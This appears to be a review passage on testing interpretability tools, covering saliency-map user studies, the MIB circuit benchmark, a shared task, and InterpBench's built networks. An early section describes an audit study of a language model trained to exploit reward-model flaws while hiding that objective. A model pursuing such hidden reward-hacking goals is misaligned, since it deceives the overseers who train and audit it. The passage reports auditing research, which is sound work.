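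They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Testers saw a classifier's predictions with maps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers of the second classifier noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Users can therefore make the wrong decision even with a tool that passes a known-answer test.

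In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a language model instead of a fault in an image classifier. They taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a chat assistant's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

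Three of the four teams found the objective that the organisers had trained into the model. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The result is encouraging for audits as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability tools, because the successful teams could also search training data that described the flaws. The organisers did not know which parts of the network carried the objective, so they could check a team's conclusion but could not have checked a proposed circuit.

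### A benchmark with one known circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, compares many tools on the same tasks. Its circuit tasks are name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Each tool has to supply circuits of nine sizes, containing from 0.1 to 50 percent of the network's connections. With m for the margin between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, the faithfulness of a circuit is

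(m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full network) − m(empty circuit))

The benchmark's distance measure is the average gap between this value and 1 across the nine sizes, so zero is best.

None of the four language models has a known circuit. The benchmark therefore also includes a small network, trained by InterpBench's method, that follows a simplified name-completion circuit. Its score is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. These are some of the results for name completion, with a random ranking for comparison:

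| Tool | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching, activity from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
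| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the known connections worse than chance. *MIB* suggests two explanations. Exact patching was run on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. Automatic Circuit Discovery also patches connections exactly, but it keeps the connections it has already deleted out of the network while it tests the rest, and it was among the best tools on InterpBench's 16 networks.

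Edge attribution patching with average activity, by contrast, did well on the known circuit, but its circuits in GPT-2 small were much less faithful than those found with activity from another prompt. The benchmark also uses activity from another prompt to test faithfulness, so, as in the x network, the score depends partly on whether the tool uses the same ablation as the test.

One small network is not enough to determine which tools are accurate. Basic edge attribution patching did poorly across InterpBench's 16 networks, but on this network it scored slightly higher than one form of integrated gradients. The table does show that a tool's faithfulness score can be a poor guide to whether it finds the right connections.

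*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and no method was best overall. One team discarded connections whose effect changed from positive to negative between samples of the data. Its distance for name completion was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in a small Qwen model, but for multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for an existing method. Another team's method had a distance of 0.02 for name completion in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in the Qwen model.

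A third team averaged the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching, which resembles a vote among programs. The average did about as well as the best of the three on the distance measure. Averaging can cancel unrelated errors, but all three versions estimate the effect of changing one connection at a time, so averaging them cannot correct for anything this approach misses.

None of the new methods has a published score on the known circuit. The competition therefore shows which methods find circuits that behave like the full model, but not which find the right circuits.

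The other half of the benchmark is about finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one in addition. To test a proposed location, researchers copy the activity there from one sum to another. Suppose the model is computing 17 + 25 = 42 and they copy the carry from 30 + 47, which has none. If they have found the carry, the answer should change to 32. When the two sums differed only in their carry, Llama seemed to represent it in the middle layers. But in those sums the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer, and the test failed completely with randomly chosen sums, so the tool had probably found the tens digit. Someone has to propose the variable and choose the sums, so this test has no known answer either.

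In the 2025 competition, one team improved the scores by letting the tool transform activations in more flexible, non-linear ways. For example, the average success rate for isolating a city's country in Llama rose from 58 to 70 percent. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible tool may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. A network built to add without a carry step would be a good control, because a tool that detects a carry there must have computed it itself.

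### Do the results carry over?

A tool that works on a built network may still fail on a naturally trained one. Some evidence suggests that InterpBench's networks are realistic enough to be informative. Gupta and colleagues compared them with networks trained normally on the same tasks, and in the example they plotted, the weights had a similar distribution. They also ran Automatic Circuit Discovery at different thresholds and measured accuracy after ablating the parts it rejected. Across 11 tasks, the results for InterpBench's networks were closer to those for normally trained networks than the results for compiled networks were. At least one weakness also showed up in both kinds of network, since attribution patching of whole parts did badly on both the known circuit and GPT-2 small in the benchmark's table.

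These comparisons involve small networks that each do one job, whereas a language model does thousands. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their tests because the networks had too few features for a meaningful result.

Special training can also give networks unusual properties. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every test. They suggest this could explain why subnetwork probing and basic edge attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, did badly. If so, part of Automatic Circuit Discovery's advantage comes from how the networks were trained and may disappear in a natural network.

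Gupta and colleagues nevertheless describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a tool that cannot find the right circuit in these networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The small gradients give reason to doubt this, as do the results for exact patching, which did worse than chance on the known circuit but gave very faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. High faithfulness doesn't prove that those circuits are right, since very different circuits can be equally faithful. But when a tool fails on a built network, researchers should investigate both the tool and the network before abandoning the tool.

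A pass can also be misleading if the built network lacks the feature that causes the tool's error. The head scorer goes wrong in GPT-2 small because of backup heads, which InterpBench's training discourages. When that training replaces a name-mover head's activity with its activity on another input, the output has to change as the circuit predicts, so a backup head that restored the original answer would be penalised. The head scorer could therefore rank the heads correctly in InterpBench's name-completion network and still be wrong about GPT-2 small.

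Researchers could build the cause of this kind of error into the test, but only if they have already thought of that cause. In a compiled network, for example, they could write a second operation that supplies the answer only when the first operation's output is missing. The head scorer would then give the first operation a score near zero, although the intact network relies on it completely.
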